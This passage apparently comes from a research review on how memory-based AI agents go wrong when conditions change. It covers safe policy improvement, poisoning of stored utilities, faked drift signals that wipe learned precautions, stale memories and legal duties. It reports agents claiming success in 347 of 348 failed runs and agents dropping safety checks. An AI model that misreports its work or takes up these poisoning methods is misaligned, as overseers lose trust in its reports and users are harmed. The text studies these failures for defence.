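Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, measured how often a statistical guarantee fails when conditions change. The guarantee is that an algorithm will replace a trusted policy only if, with 95% confidence, the new policy will do at least as well. The usual method tests this on past results and assumes that they represent the future. The researchers' method, SPIN, forecasts future results in four steps:

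1. It estimates what each policy would have earned in every past episode, by giving more weight to actions that the policy would have chosen more often.
2. It fits a trend to these estimates and extends it into the future.
3. It calculates a confidence interval for each forecast.
4. It adopts the new policy only if the lower end of its interval is above the upper end of the trusted policy's interval.

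SPIN uses one part of the data to search for a new policy and another part to test it, because the policy that looks best on the search data may do so by chance.

The table shows how often each method broke the guarantee in a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed in cycles.

| Method | No change | Slow change | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test that assumes stationarity | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
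| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The stationary test failed most often when change was slow. Faster change made past results vary more, which widened the confidence intervals, so the algorithm more often kept the trusted policy.

SPIN's guarantee holds only under strict conditions. Performance must change smoothly, so a new judge model or an overnight software release would break the guarantee. The agent's actions must not cause the change, which excludes an agent that alters its users' tastes. Every action must also have had some chance of being chosen in the past. MemRL does not meet this condition because it always takes the top-ranked entries, so no reweighting of past results can estimate what its other entries would have earned.

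### Manipulation of stored values

Someone who can influence an agent's feedback can raise an entry's stored utility while its advice is harmless. The utility then stays high after conditions change and the advice becomes harmful. With a plain average, 1,000 good uses before the invoices changed would keep the estimate above the threshold for about 528 more payments, compared with 106 after 200 good uses. A constant step size removes this advantage of a longer history.

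Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* how harmful entries can reinforce themselves. If nobody penalises a harmful action, the agent may record it as a success and repeat it. Their defence, DREAM, slightly disturbs the embedding of every entry and gradually lowers the retrieval weight of those that react unusually. It cut the success rate of one type of attack by more than 95%.

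DREAM lowers an entry's weight at a rate proportional to 1 − c, where c is a score between 0 and 1 for how useful and reliable the entry has been. A suspicious entry with a c of 0.9 loses weight a tenth as fast as one with no record. This protects good entries from false alarms, but it would also protect a bad entry whose record someone had built up in advance.

A false exception to a rule can also stay in an agent's memory until it becomes relevant to a later task. In one case from *MemSecBench* (2026), an agent reads handover notes and stores an exception to a procedure. The exception conflicts with the rules that apply during a later task, and the user's request for that task mentions neither the exception nor the memory.

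An attacker could also fake signs of change to make an agent discard precautions it has learned. If an agent clears its memory after a run of surprising results, anyone who can produce such results can cause it to clear its memory. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) illustrates the possible effect of losing a precaution. Six models each inherited a set of one-line memories. They almost always obeyed a prohibition on a tempting discount when the memories included it, but offered the discount in 32 of 150 episodes when the memories left it out, even though the source record still contained it.

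Agents may also fail to restore a precaution that they have dropped. *LongBusBench* (2026) tested agents that control buses on days when conditions changed for four hours and then reverted. One agent with a memory of past experience took 3.75 hours to abandon its old program, and returned to it in only 12% of cases when the old conditions returned. The paper's own agent abandoned the program after 2.47 hours and returned to it in 98% of cases. Here the failure affected passengers' waiting times, but in other settings it could leave an agent operating without a safety check.

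A safer design would suspend permission for risky actions at the first sign of change, but keep precautions in force until a person or a reliable test had confirmed that the agent no longer needed them. An attacker who faked a change could then make the agent too cautious, but not reckless.

### Trying doubtful options

Retrying an option can correct a value that is too low, but if failures are serious, the retry may cause the harm that the low value was preventing. If one option is to delete files without a backup, an agent with a sliding window will retry that option at regular intervals for as long as it runs.

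If the loss from each failure is limited, a careful trial can still be worthwhile. Suppose the invoice agent stopped making payments because its success rate was 90%, and a new tool may have raised the rate to 99%, at which each payment would gain 0.79 units on average. The agent resumes, but stops for good if a payment fails before it reaches 62 successes in a row. If the tool has not helped, the trial loses about 11 units on average. If it has, the agent passes the trial 54% of the time, and the expected gain over 1,000 payments is about 434 units. The trial is worth making if the chance that the tool has helped is above about 3%.

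This calculation assumes that the company can absorb a loss of 20. If a wrong payment cost 2,000, even a 99% success rate would lose money, and the agent would need about 6,000 successes to show that its rate was high enough. For such actions, and for any that could do irreversible harm, the evidence has to come from a sandbox, observation or people, as in GLOVE's variant for actions that an agent cannot repeat. Sandbox results are useful only if the sandbox matches present conditions, so they can become outdated too.

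### How much other safeguards help

One reason to expect less harm is that the base model doesn't have to follow what it retrieves. Nakayashiki's main experiment partly supports this. A prohibition had been withdrawn in the source records but remained in the agent's memory. When the researcher made sure that the agent saw the current record, it followed that record in 145 of 150 episodes. When the agent chose which two of its six memories to check, it followed the current record in only 34 of 150, because it rarely checked the outdated memory. With four checks, it checked that memory in 88.7% of episodes. The outdated memory made the agent too cautious, so the experiment does not show how readily agents would check an outdated permission.

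Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Experience Rot* that experience itself made agents check less. Six models used simulated calendar, task and mail services that changed without notice. For example, the calendar renamed its participant field from "attendees" to "guests". It still accepted the old name but stored the event without participants.

When the documentation was complete, agents without experience solved 88% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the type of change. Agents that had completed a similar task before the change solved only 26% to 49%, even though they could have found the current documentation with one search. At most 6% of these experienced agents looked at it before acting. When the documentation left out what a value meant, agents succeeded 63% of the time without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience.

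The agents also reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation. If the evaluator relies on the agent's report, nearly all of these failures would earn the reward for a success, and the stale stored value would stay high or even rise.

Warnings and instructions had uneven effects. A notice that the service had changed, with a version number, raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised success to 99% when it came with the request, but lowered it to 29% when it was in the system prompt. If the documentation lacked the answer, the instruction hardly helped. Telling agents to read back the stored result raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% without, but more than doubled the number of model calls. An agent can also read back a result only after it has acted, so it can correct a calendar entry but may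 not be able to recover a payment.

A general warning about memory also only partly helped. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references and decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a subtler failure, in which an outdated memory influences an answer even though the agent has recognised a newer one. In one case, a user asked for resources on Indian classical music, and the agent found suitable ones but still linked them to the user's former interest in Pacific Island rhythms.

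The risk is also smaller for agents that run only briefly, if they start each session with an empty memory. But in the *Experience Rot* tests, even one earlier task lowered success to 46%, and ten lowered it to 26%. Outdated experience also did harm across sessions. When agents wrote notes after one session and read them in another, it lowered success by 20 to 30 percentage points compared with valid experience. The drop was 53 points when the earlier task was still in the conversation.

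Regular retesting is a stronger safeguard, and it is necessary because agents may not recover by themselves. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, unsafe behaviour rose early and did not return to its original level in any model, even in runs of more than 800 steps. Some evaluators already test for this kind of harm. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, includes a test of agents that reuse highly rated past interactions.

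But the retest has to use the agent's own memory. When Xu and colleagues gave agents a hand-written history that included a step for checking the result, the agents copied that step and solved 88% of the tasks after a change. With their own experience, they solved 46%. A test with the hand-written history would have shown only about a fifth of the harm.

### Legal duties for systems that keep learning

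The European Union's AI Act, as published in 2024, sets duties for providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. If a system continues to learn in use, its provider must remove or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and to check that the system still complies with the Act.

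An agent like MemRL in such a product would have a feedback loop, because its choices determine which rewards it receives. The duty to check outputs works better for overvalued entries than for undervalued ones, because an entry the agent has stopped using doesn't affect any outputs.

In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments to the EU AI Act. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the resulting regulation moved the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Another group of high-risk systems has until August 2028. The duties in Article 15 therefore do not apply yet. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments as more cosmetic than real and as mainly buying time.

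In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain changes in advance. Congress created this option in December 2022 in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If the FDA authorises a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission for each one. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

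The AI Act similarly does not require a new assessment for a change that the provider planned and documented in the original one. For a system with stored utilities, a provider could describe the update rule in advance and limit how far the values may move, but could not predict the values that the rule would produce under a new evaluator or with new users. A workable plan would therefore have to name the changes that trigger a new test and stop the agent from acting on the affected values until the agent passes.
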